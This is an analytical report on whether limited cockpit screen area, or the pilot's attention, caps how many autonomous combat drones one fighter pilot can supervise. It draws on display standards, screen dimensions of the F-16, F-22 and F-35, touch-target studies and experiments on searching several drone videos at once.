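# Cockpit display limits on one pilot supervising several autonomous aircraft

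## Supervising autonomous aircraft from a fighter cockpit

Several air forces plan to send crewed fighters into combat alongside uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) that fly themselves, with the fighter pilot directing them from the cockpit. The pilot assigns a UAV a task, such as searching an area or striking a target, and its software works out how to carry it out. The US Air Force calls its jets of this type Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center expect in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* that managing UAVs will become a main function of the fighter pilot and that classic piloting duties will become less important.

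A fighter cockpit has limited room for screens, and the pilot already needs most of it to fly their own aircraft and manage its sensors and weapons. Screen space, the pilot's attention or the quality of the automation may limit how many UAVs the pilot can supervise, and their effects are hard to separate.

### From piloting to supervising

Remote piloting takes at least one person per aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, cites the American civil rule for small drones, which requires a waiver for one person to work the controls, or serve as pilot in command or visual observer, for more than one drone at a time. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, described the same ratio for military drones in 2019.

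Supervisory control is a way around that limit. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a National Research Council workshop report, uses the term for the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The term applies to chemical plants and industrial robots as well as aircraft. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience.

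For a pilot with four UAVs, planning might mean deciding which UAV searches which valley, and programming means entering those orders into the system. The pilot then monitors the UAVs for a long period. If one turns back early, the pilot has to diagnose the cause, such as low fuel, a fault or a lost data link, and decide whether to give its task to another. Monitoring and diagnosis both depend on information about the UAVs' condition, which in a cockpit comes mostly from a display.

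*Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 U.S. Air Force slide briefing, contrasts direct control of remotely piloted aircraft with "intent-based commands and monitoring" for collaborative combat aircraft. The slides also divide the work among several controllers. Maintenance crews launch the aircraft, air traffic control or the autonomy itself handles them near the airfield, and command centres track the whole force. The fighter pilot handles the tactical part, where the situation is likely to change fastest.

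One person can supervise several aircraft in this way, at least under some conditions. According to *GURU*, a single mission commander supervised a group of cooperating aircraft in DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), and some of the trials took place with communications offline and GPS unavailable. However, a mission commander does not have to fly a fighter while supervising the group.

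### What the pilot is doing at the same time

Ground studies of supervision can give people plenty of display space. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) gave each mission commander three 70-inch screens and a 55-inch touchscreen table. With these displays, the commander oversaw three semi-autonomous UAVs protecting a convoy, while three simulated operators did part of the work.

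A fighter pilot has nothing like it and is busier to begin with. Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots* quotes the historian Peter Aleshire on the F-16. He says its head-up display (the glass plate in the pilot's line of sight) presents 20 pieces of information about the aircraft, while the switches on the stick offer about 16 choices. Aleshire was writing in 2004 about pilots who had no UAVs to supervise.

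In some fighters, a second crew member could take on part of the supervision. According to *Always in (partner) action*, the front-seater in two-seat versions of the Super Hornet and the Eurofighter usually flies, navigates and talks to air traffic control, while the back-seater may run weapons and electronic warfare or watch the sensors. The F-22, which will be the first fighter to control CCA, has only one seat. Lockheed Martin (2025) presents command of drones from single-seat aircraft as a breakthrough. TWZ, an aviation news outlet, has reported doubts about whether tablets, the first choice of control device, suit such aircraft.

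Fighter pilots also work under physical strain. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, lists acceleration, the risk of oxygen shortage, heat strain, fatigue, vibration and time pressure among the conditions of the job. Midwood also cautions that automating the flying may not fully free the pilot for other tasks. It may reduce manual work but add other demands, because pilots can lose track of which mode the automation is in and must still step in, rarely and at short notice, when it fails.

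The number of UAVs that people can manage from a ground station is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of how many a pilot can manage from a cockpit. It is not a strict upper bound, because Jei and colleagues recruited mostly cadets and student veterans, and a trained fighter pilot may well divide attention better than those participants did.

### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on in a changing environment. Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* set out the standard model, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

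If a UAV on radar watch is burning fuel faster than planned, a pilot who has seen the fuel figure has reached the first level of situation awareness. The second level is realising that the UAV cannot finish its watch, and the third is foreseeing that the formation will have no radar cover to the north in eight minutes. A pilot can read the figure on a display without reaching the second or third level. Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on how well people take in and interpret such information.

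Autonomy gives the pilot more to keep track of. Midwood argues that, besides the UAV's position and fuel, the pilot needs to understand the system's capabilities and limits, its current mode, its intent and its confidence level. Each of these could be displayed on the screen, but Midwood cautions that displaying information indiscriminately can add to the pilot's workload.

Workload is the mental effort that a set of tasks demands from a person at a given time. Researchers have never agreed on a formal definition, as *Dual Frequency Head Maps* points out, but most definitions compare a task's demands with the person's capacity to meet them. *Human Mental Workload*, a 2022 survey that tries to merge the competing definitions, treats that capacity as "a finite pool of resources" that a task activates to varying degrees.

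High workload and poor awareness often occur together, but a pilot with too little to do may also lose track of what the automation is doing. Midwood therefore rejects minimum workload as a design target. A display that reduces workload by leaving out information does not necessarily help the pilot supervise better.

### The American programme in December 2026

In mid-June 2026 the U.S. Air Force ordered two CCA designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. It planned to have over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). By the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing the FQ-42 (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In September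 the service raised its near-term goal to at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $1.4 billion for CCA development and $1.1 billion for buying the aircraft (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*).

The Air Force is buying the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft. Six companies hold contracts for it, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) won production options to compete in two six-month rounds. The Air Force intends to pick the main supplier by summer 2027. Production of the aircraft has started about a year before the service plans to settle on the software, which will determine how much the aircraft can do alone and how much supervision they will need from pilots.

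F-22 pilots will be the first to control CCA from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a prototype Fury in flight. CCA should begin entering service around the end of the decade. Nobody has publicly set the number of CCA per fighter, and past proposals range from three to eight.

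Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, said on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" is already overwhelming operators in real time (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Cropsey was speaking at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. With CCA, Cropsey said, the system will collect data from every available sensor, try to interpret it and pass the result to the one person responsible for lethal decisions. "I think we risk drowning people in the data", Cropsey warned, once all of it is connected.

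Cropsey's model for a solution was the phone, which is enormously complex inside but simple to use. If the decision is not largely intuitive to the person in the fight, the Air Force probably has not got the design right. The quoted remarks are about cognitive load and simple decisions, not screen size, so the warning fits the view that attention is the scarce resource at least as well as the view that display area is.

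### The argument from display area

The case for display area as the limit has four premises:

1. The display area that a pilot can see, read and operate in flight is small, and the pilot's own aircraft takes up most of it.
2. Each added UAV brings information that the pilot needs.
3. Information that is not on the current view costs the pilot time to reach, or goes unnoticed.
4. Supervision depends on the awareness that the pilot loses in this way.

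If all four hold, display area caps the number of UAVs that one pilot can supervise.

A demonstrator cockpit by Collins Aerospace illustrates the second premise. According to the defence publisher Janes, it shows each UAV's communication links, weapon status, sensor status and remaining time on station. A display on the right adds the current task and the time to the next one. That makes six items per UAV and 24 for a group of four, more than Aleshire counted on the F-16's head-up display. Counting items is a crude measure because a small symbol takes less room than a line of text, but the total grows with every aircraft.

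The amount a pilot has to monitor may grow faster than the number of aircraft. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, a study of ground operators, reports that monitoring and sensor tasks rose in step with the number of UAVs, while interactions between UAVs rose exponentially. If an interaction means a pair of aircraft that might get in each other's way, the growth is quadratic rather than exponential, with three pairs for three aircraft, 15 for six and 28 for eight. That is still a lot to display if the pilot needs to see every pair.

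Ernst and colleagues designed a display for fighter pilots managing UAVs. A mission plan had too many parameters to fit on the top layer without making it harder for the pilot to find the one they needed. The team kept a summary permanently in view and put the rest behind a click, so reaching those details takes the pilot extra time and attention.

Let *A* be the free display area and *a* the area that each UAV needs. The pilot can then keep at most *A*/*a* UAVs in full view. Let *T* be the time per minute that the pilot can spare for supervision and *t* the time that each UAV takes. The pilot then has enough time for at most *T*/*t* UAVs. The smaller of these two numbers is the limit. A pilot can exceed *A*/*a* by paging between views, but this increases *t*. A shortage of display area then looks like a shortage of attention, so finding that pilots are overloaded is not enough to establish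 the cause.

One rival view is that *T*/*t* is the smaller number anyway. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, warn that putting several UAVs under one operator makes missions more complex and may exceed human cognitive limits. They suggest AI support for mission planning and management as one way to cope. The command-centre experiment by Jei and colleagues also supports this view. An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze, and if the commander missed a crucial change for three seconds, the system showed a warning message, changed a colour or made part of the display blink. Performance improved significantly, although 88% of participants did not notice the cues. The screens were the same size with and without the cues, so people had been overlooking things even with four large displays.

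That is decent evidence that attention can run short where display area is plentiful. It doesn't show which runs short first in a cockpit, where both are scarce. A direct test would keep the pilots, tasks and automation the same and change only the screen size. If pilots could supervise no more UAVs with the larger screen, display area was not limiting them.

The other rival view is that the second premise is wrong because, with good enough autonomy, the pilot does not need most of the information. Seck reports that Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter acquisition portfolio, has described pilots moving toward this view. At first they wanted every bit of information about the CCA and control over everything it did. As they grew more comfortable, Helfrich said, their answer became "Nah, I don't need to see that."

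German Air Force pilots gave a more mixed answer when Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues showed them a mock-up of a UAV management display. They wanted the UAVs to fly as autonomously as possible to keep their own workload down. They found the risk information too detailed but asked for more information on the map, so even pilots who favour high autonomy may want some parts of the display to show more.

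The pilots in Helfrich's story may have learned which details they could safely ignore, or they may have stopped checking because nothing had gone wrong so far. The two probably feel much the same to the pilots. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give pilots UAVs that sometimes make mistakes and record whether the pilots notice.

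## How much information a cockpit display can hold

The first two premises of the argument from display area can be partly checked by measurement. One depends on the size of the screens and what they already show, and the other on how much space a readable summary of one UAV needs. Manufacturers and researchers have published enough dimensions for a rough calculation, although some inputs are still guesses.

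### The screens in three fighters

F-22 pilots will be the first to control CCA from the air, so their cockpit matters most in the short run. *Lockheed F-22 Raptor* (Brower, 2001) describes four main screens below the pilot's line of sight, one measuring 8 by 8 inches and three measuring 6 by 6 inches. The centre screen shows a map of the tactical situation, with friendly aircraft, threats, waypoints and the F-22's own heading. The pilot uses the left screen to select targets and check missile ranges, and the right screen to assess enemy weapons and choose countermeasures. The lower screen covers weapons and other stores, engine performance and the external doors. HowStuffWorks also lists two smaller screens for communications, navigation, identification and flight information. The design left no screen spare, though Brower was writing before the F-22 entered service and the software may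 have changed since.

The F-35 has a single touchscreen measuring 20 by 8 inches. *The F-35 Cockpit* (Skaff, 2012), written by a former F-16 pilot who worked on the cockpit for Lockheed Martin, explains that the pilot can divide the screen into as many as 12 windows, four large ones and eight small ones along the bottom. In one example, three large windows show the tactical picture, the targeting camera image and the radar image. An earlier version of the screen measured 16 by 9 inches and had three large windows. It worked, but pilots asked for a fourth even though they had no UAVs to supervise at the time.

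The tactical picture alone can fill most of the F-35's screen. SLDinfo's *An Overview of The F-35 Cockpit* (2012) says that the picture measures 10 by 7 inches and that the pilot can have two of them open at once. Two side by side would cover all of the screen except a strip one inch high.

The F-16 has much less room. The older cockpit has two screens, each 4.24 inches square, according to Marsh's Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *The Impact of Changing the Size of Aircraft Radar Displays* (2020). The US Air Force has been adding a 6-by-8-inch centre screen, but it replaces the mechanical flight gauges, so it must also show the flight instruments. Marsh assumed that these would occupy the bottom two inches. AIN's *Elbit Delivers Big New Display for F-16 Upgrade* (2014) describes a similar change on the F-16V, where a large centre display replaces electromechanical instruments and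 also shows sensor imagery.

| Fighter | Main built-in screens | Total area |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 with the new centre screen | Two of 4.24 × 4.24 in, one of 6 × 8 in | 84 sq in (540 cm²) |
| F-22 | One of 8 × 8 in, three of 6 × 6 in | 172 sq in (1,110 cm²) |
| F-35 | One of 20 × 8 in | 160 sq in (1,030 cm²) |

The F-22's cockpit displays have a total area slightly smaller than two sheets of A4 paper. The mission commander in the command-centre experiment by Jei and colleagues had more than 40 times as much screen area, assuming those screens had the usual widescreen shape.

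Designers cannot easily make the F-35's screen larger. FlightGlobal quoted John Borghese, a vice-president of Kaiser Electronics, which developed an early version of the screen, as saying that 20 by 8 inches was the largest size that could fit in the cockpit. Pilots also cannot count on having the whole screen. Skaff describes it as two 10-by-8-inch displays side by side, for redundancy. In Aviation Week's *Wrong LCD Configuration*, the manufacturer, L-3, instead describes one panel with separate electronics for the left and right sides. Either way, the design is meant to keep one half working if the other fails, so a layout for supervising UAVs should still be usable on 10 by 8 inches.

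The first premise therefore looks sound. The F-16 is the clearest case, because its pilots were short of display space before anyone proposed having them supervise UAVs. Marsh reports that they have to zoom and pan to see what their sensors have found, or hide layers of information.

### Why extra pixels would not help much

L3Harris' *PANTHR Large Area Display*, a cockpit screen with the same dimensions as the F-35's, has 2,560 by 1,024 pixels at 128 pixels per inch, so each pixel is about 0.2 mm wide. Marsh used a digital model of the F-16 cockpit to estimate that the pilot's eye is about 34 inches (86 cm) from the screens. At that distance, one pixel spans roughly 0.8 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), slightly less than the smallest detail a person with normal eyesight can resolve, which is about one arcminute. Finer pixels would make the edges of letters smoother, but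 the pilot still could not read much smaller letters.

What counts for legibility is the angle that a character spans at the eye. The height *h* of a character that spans an angle *θ* at a distance *d* is

*h* = 2*d* tan(*θ*/2)

A character that subtends 20 arcminutes at 70 cm is 2 × 700 mm × tan(10 arcminutes), or about 4.1 mm, tall. At Marsh's distance of 86 cm, the same character has to be 5.0 mm tall. Because letters grow in width as well as height, the same text then takes up about 50% more screen.

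The figure of 20 arcminutes is illustrative. No single value is required, because text, symbols and aircraft differ. The current American handbook for cockpit screens, the Department of Defense's *Electronically / Optically Generated Airborne Displays* (2020), supplies sample paragraphs and guidance that each programme can use to write its own specification. SAE International's *AIR1093B Numeral, Letter and Symbol Dimensions for Aircraft Instrument Displays* (2020) recommends minimum sizes but warns that exact rules for every installation are very difficult to establish because so many variables affect legibility. It also says that designers usually lack the space to give characters their best size and must fit the information into the space they have.

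*MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US military standard for display symbols, requires the map symbol for a single local track (an aircraft the system is following) to span 7.3 to 10.2 milliradians, or about 25 to 35 arcminutes. At the 50 cm viewing distance used in the standard, the smallest allowed symbol is 3.7 mm across. At 86 cm, the allowed range would be 6.3 to 8.8 mm. If cockpit text had to be as large as these symbols, the 5 mm character would be too small.

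Bailey (1994), an engineer at Lockheed Sanders Avionics, lists readability in sunlight and compatibility with night-vision goggles among the requirements that shaped the F-22's displays, along with limited panel area, redundancy, weight, power and cost. Sunlight on a screen reduces the contrast between text and background, so a character that is comfortable to read in a simulator may be too small in flight. It may also be too small for a pilot who can only glance at the screen before looking outside again. A calculation based on the smallest legible text will therefore tend to overstate how much information fits.

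### Fingers, gloves and vibration

If the pilot gives orders by touching the screen, the buttons have to be large enough to hit. MIL-STD-1472, the US military's general standard for human engineering, sets minimum sizes. Ray, Michelson and colleagues report the figures from the 2012 edition, MIL-STD-1472G, in *Touch Zone Sizing for Mobile Devices in Military Applications*: 15 mm square for bare fingers and 20 mm square for gloved ones, with 3 mm between buttons. Document Center's *Human Engineering* lists a later edition, MIL-STD-1472H, which may set different values. Apple's guideline for the iPad was 8.5 mm square, less than a fifth of the area of the 1472G minimum for gloved fingers.

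Ray and colleagues tested both sets of sizes on six people in the back of an SUV. Each had an iPad strapped to one thigh and pressed numbered buttons while a researcher drove at about 5 miles per hour over paved and gravel roads. With Apple's sizes, participants activated a wrong button an average of 3.7 times in 50 trials with bare hands and 6.3 times in flying gloves. They activated no wrong buttons with the military sizes.

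Even with larger buttons, participants in gloves touched the screen without activating anything about 13 times in 50 trials, apparently mostly because the tablet registered the touch as the start of a scroll. Two of the six participants also had gloves that were too big for them. The exact rates mean little for a cockpit, because six people are very few and a slow car is a milder setting than a fighter. The absence of wrong activations is more useful, since ordering the wrong UAV to attack would be much worse than having to press twice.

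Avsar, Fischer and Rodden arrived at similar sizes in a study with search-and-rescue helicopter crews. They found 15 mm targets large enough for non-safety-critical tablet applications, but recommend about 20 mm for safety-critical tasks and for fixed displays that pilots must stretch out an arm to reach. Commanding an armed UAV is surely safety-critical. Yang and colleagues mention other causes of accidental touches, including hand tremor from tired muscles and having to use the left hand, which is weaker for most pilots.

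Sixty-four 20 mm touch buttons with 3 mm gaps would fill the F-22's centre screen. Skaff notes that F-35 pilots can select items with a cursor or their voice as well as by touch, and F-16 pilots press buttons on the stick or around the edge of the screen. With those other controls, an item on the screen only has to be legible.

### What the pilot needs to know about each UAV

The most systematic list comes from a much simpler aircraft. Cummings, Marquez and Visser (2007), in *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation*, studied the Shadow, a reconnaissance UAV that needed two people on the ground, one to look after the aircraft and one to operate its camera. They wanted to find out what displays would allow one person to do both jobs. From interviews with experts and a review of training documents, they compiled the information that someone looking after a single Shadow needs. It included:

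- airspeed, pitch, roll, heading, barometer reading and identity
- position, and the range that the remaining fuel allows
- current, planned and past flight path, any loiter pattern, and the waypoints with arrival times
- terrain, weather, other aircraft and targets
- closed or hostile airspace

At the time, no single Shadow display showed all this information. A fighter pilot should be able to do without some of it, because nobody has to watch the pitch and roll of a UAV that flies itself, and terrain, weather and airspace belong on a map the pilot already has. But the Shadow list leaves out weapons, and a pilot assigning tasks needs to know what each UAV is doing and will do next. A reasonable minimum for a CCA has eight items. The entries in the middle column are invented examples.

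| Item | Example | Most compact form |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 40 nautical miles north-east at 30,000 feet | Map symbol |
| Task | Jamming a radar | One word |
| Next action | Turning for home in 4 minutes | One word and a number |
| Fuel | 24 minutes left on station | Number, or an area on the map |
| Weapons | Two missiles ready | Icon |
| Sensor state | Radar working, camera failed | Icon |
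| Data link | Lost 20 seconds ago | Icon |
| Health | Engine fault | Icon |

A Task & Purpose reporter tried the Collins Aerospace demonstrator cockpit in 2022 with six simulated UAVs, and the mission suggests when the less prominent items on the display matter. After a sensor failure, one UAV could no longer jam the enemy, so Britt Hurst, a former F-15 pilot who worked for the company, sent it to loiter and gave its task to another. A bomb-carrying UAV then had a weapons failure, and enemy fire destroyed two more. Bomb and lightning-bolt icons showed which aircraft could strike and which could jam, and a racetrack symbol marked one that was loitering.

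This was a sales demonstration, presumably written to include many failures. But each failure changed what the pilot could ask of the remaining aircraft, and a map of the UAVs' positions would not have shown any of them. The pilot may need to see the status of working sensors all the time, or may only need to be told when one fails. An icon that appears only after a failure takes up no space while the sensors work, but the pilot then has to trust that a missing icon means a working sensor.

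Good design can also reduce the space that each item needs. When Cummings and colleagues rearranged the Shadow's panel for identification codes, they grouped related controls and removed settings that nobody used, which made the panel about 25% smaller. In the earlier formula *A*/*a*, cutting *a* by 25% makes room for a third more UAVs. They also replaced the fuel number with a map that greyed out the area the UAV could no longer reach, so the operator did not have to work out the range from fuel and airspeed. This clearly helps with one UAV, but four overlapping grey areas could be hard to tell apart.

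### What grows faster than the number of aircraft

At eight items per UAV, a display has to show 32 items for four UAVs and 64 for eight. Information about terrain, weather and airspace limits hardly grows as long as the UAVs are working in the same area, because they can all be shown on one map.

The number of pairs of UAVs that might get in each other's way grows faster than the number of UAVs. For *n* UAVs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four UAVs and 28 for eight. Including the pilot's own fighter, which can also get in the way, raises the totals to 10 and 36. The number of ways to divide work among the UAVs grows faster still. If there are as many targets as UAVs and each UAV takes a different one, there are 24 ways to assign four UAVs and 40,320 ways to assign eight.

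Almost none of this information needs screen space. A map with eight aircraft symbols already shows all 28 horizontal separations, and software can check every pair and alert the pilot to any that are too close. It can also search the 40,320 assignments and propose a few. The faster-growing quantities therefore add more work for the automation, and for a pilot who wants to understand its choices, than they add to the display.

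Altitude is an exception. In an example from Cummings and colleagues, a UAV's route appeared on the map to cross prohibited airspace, but a side view showed that it passed underneath. Their side view plots the terrain along one UAV's route, so four UAVs on different routes would need four side views, or the pilot would have to call them up one at a time.

Crowding is another problem. Suppose the F-22's 8-inch map covers 160 nautical miles from edge to edge. One mile is then 1.27 mm on the screen, and the smallest symbol allowed by *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, 6.3 mm at this viewing distance, covers 5 miles. The symbols of UAVs flying closer together than that will overlap. Marsh points out that real aircraft and ground threats tend to cluster, unlike the evenly scattered items in most laboratory experiments on visual search. Zooming in separates the symbols but removes more distant aircraft from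 the map.

### A worked example

The following calculation estimates how many UAV summaries fit on a screen if the pilot must be able to read and touch each one. The layout is illustrative and doesn't exactly match any manufacturer's.

Each UAV has a rectangular status block with three lines. The first line shows its number and task, the second shows its next action and the minutes until then, and the third shows the minutes of fuel left on station and four icons for weapons, sensor, data link and health. The map shows its position. The characters are 5 mm tall, as worked out above for 20 arcminutes at 86 cm. Each character takes up 4 mm of width, including spacing, and the lines are 7.5 mm apart. With ten characters per line and a narrow margin, the block measures 45 by 25 mm. The whole block acts as one button, larger than the 20 mm minimum for gloves, and there are 3 mm between blocks.

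A screen of width *W* and height *H*, both in millimetres, then holds

⌊(*W* + 3)/48⌋ × ⌊(*H* + 3)/28⌋

blocks, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The F-22's centre screen is 203 mm on each side, which gives 4 columns and 7 rows, or 28 blocks. For comparison with the other screens, the calculation treats it as a touchscreen.

The tablet is an iPad the same size as the one Ray and colleagues used, with a screen of about 148 by 197 mm. A tablet on the thigh is closer to the eye than the instrument panel is, so the assumed viewing distance is 70 cm. At that distance, the text can shrink to 4.1 mm and the block to 37 by 21 mm.

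Supervision also requires a map. In 2021, General Atomics had someone aboard a small turboprop command an Avenger drone from a tablet. A picture in The War Zone's *Here’s How Fighter Pilots Could Control “Loyal Wingmen” Via A Tablet* shows a map filling most of the screen, with a wheel of commands such as "loiter" near the bottom. The last column of the table reserves three quarters of each screen for a map and puts the blocks in a strip down the side or along the bottom.

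| Screen | Blocks on the whole screen | Blocks beside a map |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 centre screen, 8 × 8 in | 28 | 7 |
| F-22 smaller screen, 6 × 6 in | 15 | 3 |
| F-35 tactical window, 10 × 7 in | 30 | 6 |
| iPad on the thigh | 24 | 6 |

The tablet figure is plausible because Ray and colleagues built a 30-button grid for gloved hands on the same device. When a map shares the screen, three of the four screens in the example have room for four UAVs, and none has room for eight, the top of the range in past proposals.

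The number of blocks that fit is sensitive to the assumed text size. If the text has to be a quarter larger, to match the smallest track symbol in *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)* at 6.3 mm, the block grows to about 56 by 31 mm. It is then too wide for the strip beside the F-22's map, so the display holds only the three blocks that fit underneath, instead of seven.

Shortening the text has much less effect. Without its third line, the block would need only 17.5 mm of height, but a gloved finger still requires 20 mm, so the strip would hold eight blocks instead of seven. With a cursor, it would hold ten. Separate buttons for each UAV reduce the number of UAVs that fit. The strip has room for 16 buttons. If the pilot needs five commands permanently on the screen for each UAV, such as "attack", "jam", "loiter", "rejoin" and "go home", that is enough for three UAVs, with no status text. A designer would almost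 certainly let the pilot select a UAV first and then show only its commands, although this adds a step.

Reading the blocks also takes time. According to Marsh, the eye sees sharp detail only in the central 2 degrees of vision, which at 86 cm is a patch about 3 cm wide. A 4.5 cm block therefore takes at least two fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot). At three or four fixations a second, the rate Marsh gives for items that need close inspection, seven blocks take about four seconds. A fighter at 480 knots travels roughly a kilometre in that time, while the pilot isn't looking outside.

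### Room for four, probably not for eight

Fitting four UAVs on the displays of an F-22 or F-35 looks feasible, but they would displace other information. The F-22's centre map now fills its whole screen, so the pilot would lose a quarter of it. The pilot could instead use the whole lower screen for status blocks, which would easily fit eight UAVs, but would then have to look elsewhere for weapons and engine data. The F-16 has less display space to spare. The 6-by-6-inch area left on its new centre screen has room for three status blocks beside a map.

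The second premise, that each added UAV brings information the pilot needs, is only partly true. A map symbol of the largest allowed size covers about 0.2% of the F-22's centre screen, while a status block with its gaps covers more than 3%. Text and icons about the UAV's condition therefore take up most of the space, and how much of this must always be visible depends on how reliable the automation is and how the pilot divides up the work. If pilots can safely leave a UAV's condition to the software until something fails, *a* falls sharply and the screen could hold many more aircraft than the table shows.

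The calculation can rule out a particular layout, such as eight full status blocks beside a map on one screen, but not the supervision of eight UAVs, because a designer can shorten the blocks, use a second screen or move details to another page, which the pilot would need time to open. More area does not always help either. In some conditions, Marsh's participants took longer to find a target on the larger of the two F-16 screens.

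A pilot cannot necessarily manage every UAV that fits on the screen. The F-22's centre screen can hold 28 legible blocks if the pilot gives up the map, and reading each of them once would take about 16 seconds. A pilot flying a fighter in combat is very unlikely to keep up with 28 UAVs, so time and attention must limit the number before screen space does.

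## The trade-off between detail and overview

The third premise of the argument from display area is that the pilot needs time to reach information outside the current view, or doesn't notice it. Keeping everything in view avoids that delay, but a crowded display takes longer to read. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with people sitting at a desk with no aircraft to fly.

### Three ways to make the information fit

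A map, the status of four UAVs and a picture from one UAV's camera may not all fit on a cockpit display at a comfortable size. The designer can make everything smaller or pack it more tightly, but this produces clutter, meaning displayed items that slow or spoil the search for the item the pilot needs. Clutter depends on the task as well as on what is displayed. Weather symbols get in the way when the pilot is looking for a missile site, but the pilot needs them to choose a route.

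The designer can instead move some of the information to other pages. The pilot then needs time and attention to reach it, because they have to remember that the page exists, open it, find the item and return to what they were doing. If something changes while the page is closed, they may never see it. Many designs mix the two approaches, like the German display that keeps a summary in view and puts the details behind a click.

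Changing the scale of the map is another way out. If a map of width *W* covers a ground distance *D*, two objects a distance *x* apart on the ground appear *xW*/*D* apart on the screen. To stop symbols of width *g* from overlapping, the map can cover at most

*D* = *xW*/*g*

On the F-22's 203 mm centre screen, 6.3 mm symbols for two missile launchers one nautical mile apart overlap unless the map is no more than 32 nautical miles across. A pilot who zooms in to that scale from a map 160 nautical miles across loses sight of about 96% of the area.

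Scale can also affect how pilots judge distance. In *Display Size Contamination of Attentional and Spatial Tasks*, pilots were more likely to overestimate the gap between their own aircraft and a hazard when they saw it on a large display. When the researchers changed the size by compressing one axis of a three-dimensional display, the overestimates led to unsafe routes. Zooming in on a flat map differs from these changes in display size, so the findings are only weak evidence that a pilot who has just zoomed in may think a threat is further away than it is.

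### Clutter, workload and layout

A pilot may be slow to find something because the display is cluttered or badly laid out, or because the pilot is overloaded, and removing symbols helps only with the clutter.

Clutter, unlike workload, can be estimated from the picture alone. In *A Model of Clutter for Complex, Multivariate Geospatial Displays*, Lohrenz, Trafton and colleagues estimated it from clusters of colour and compared the results with people's ratings of how cluttered various displays looked. A display would get the same score whether the pilot was cruising or evading a missile, even though the pilot's workload would differ.

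Layout affects operators' performance even when the amount of information stays the same. *Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (Rabe and Hansman, 2016) reports four simulator experiments with 80 people in total. Operators of a single UAV often have to combine a map with north at the top, a view along the aircraft's nose and a picture from a camera that may point in any direction. When the researchers aligned these views, people oriented themselves and found targets faster. Adding a north arrow to the camera picture, which is accepted practice, helped with basic orientation but made no significant difference to finding targets.

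A fighter pilot with four UAVs could have a map and four camera pictures, each facing a different direction. If the pilot struggled, turning the pictures to match the map might help more than removing information, but a designer could wrongly conclude that the display had too much on it.

### Several videos on one screen

*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) tested how well people search videos from several UAVs at once. The participants were military and civilian employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, using desktop monitors.

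In the first experiment, 24 people looked for targets such as tanks and a missile launcher in one-minute clips filmed from a very small aircraft. They watched one, two or four clips at a time, each in its own quarter of a 20-inch monitor, and also had to count man-made objects. They found about 75% of the targets regardless of the number of clips, but the average number of false alarms (clicks on something that was not a target) rose from 1.37 with one clip to 2.16 with two and 4.83 with four.

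The clips had been short and contained few targets, which might have hidden a drop in detection. The second experiment therefore had eighteen people search simulated five-minute videos, each with 250 parked vehicles, ten of which were targets. This time detection fell from 97.5% with one video to 90.8% with four, and the average workload score on a standard questionnaire rose from 11 to 56.

For two thirds of the participants, software also drew coloured corners around suspected targets. This made no measurable difference to detection or workload. Carretta and colleagues suggest that people still had to scan all the videos to see the corners, and that sound or touch cues might work better. With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Detection was also so high without the software that it left little room for improvement.

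The third experiment is the closest to a test of display area. Sixteen people watched one or four videos at two sizes. The large videos measured 5 by 6¾ inches, and the small ones were about half as wide and half as high, with a quarter of the pixels. These were the results with four videos:

| Measure, four videos | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 68.31% | 68.31% |
| Average false alarms | 3.25 | 1.87 |
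| Workload score | 55.15 | 54.40 |

The identical detection rates are partly luck. Individual participants varied enough that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sizes extends about 5.6 percentage points in either direction. The difference in false alarms was statistically significant, but it was one of ten comparisons between the sizes. If the comparisons were independent and size made no difference, the chance of at least one result this strong would be roughly one in five. The effect is probably real, since a smaller picture plausibly makes it harder to tell a target from something similar, but the study would be worth repeating with more people.

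If the effect is real, the smaller videos led to more mistakes without making the task feel much harder, so a test that measured only workload would have missed it.

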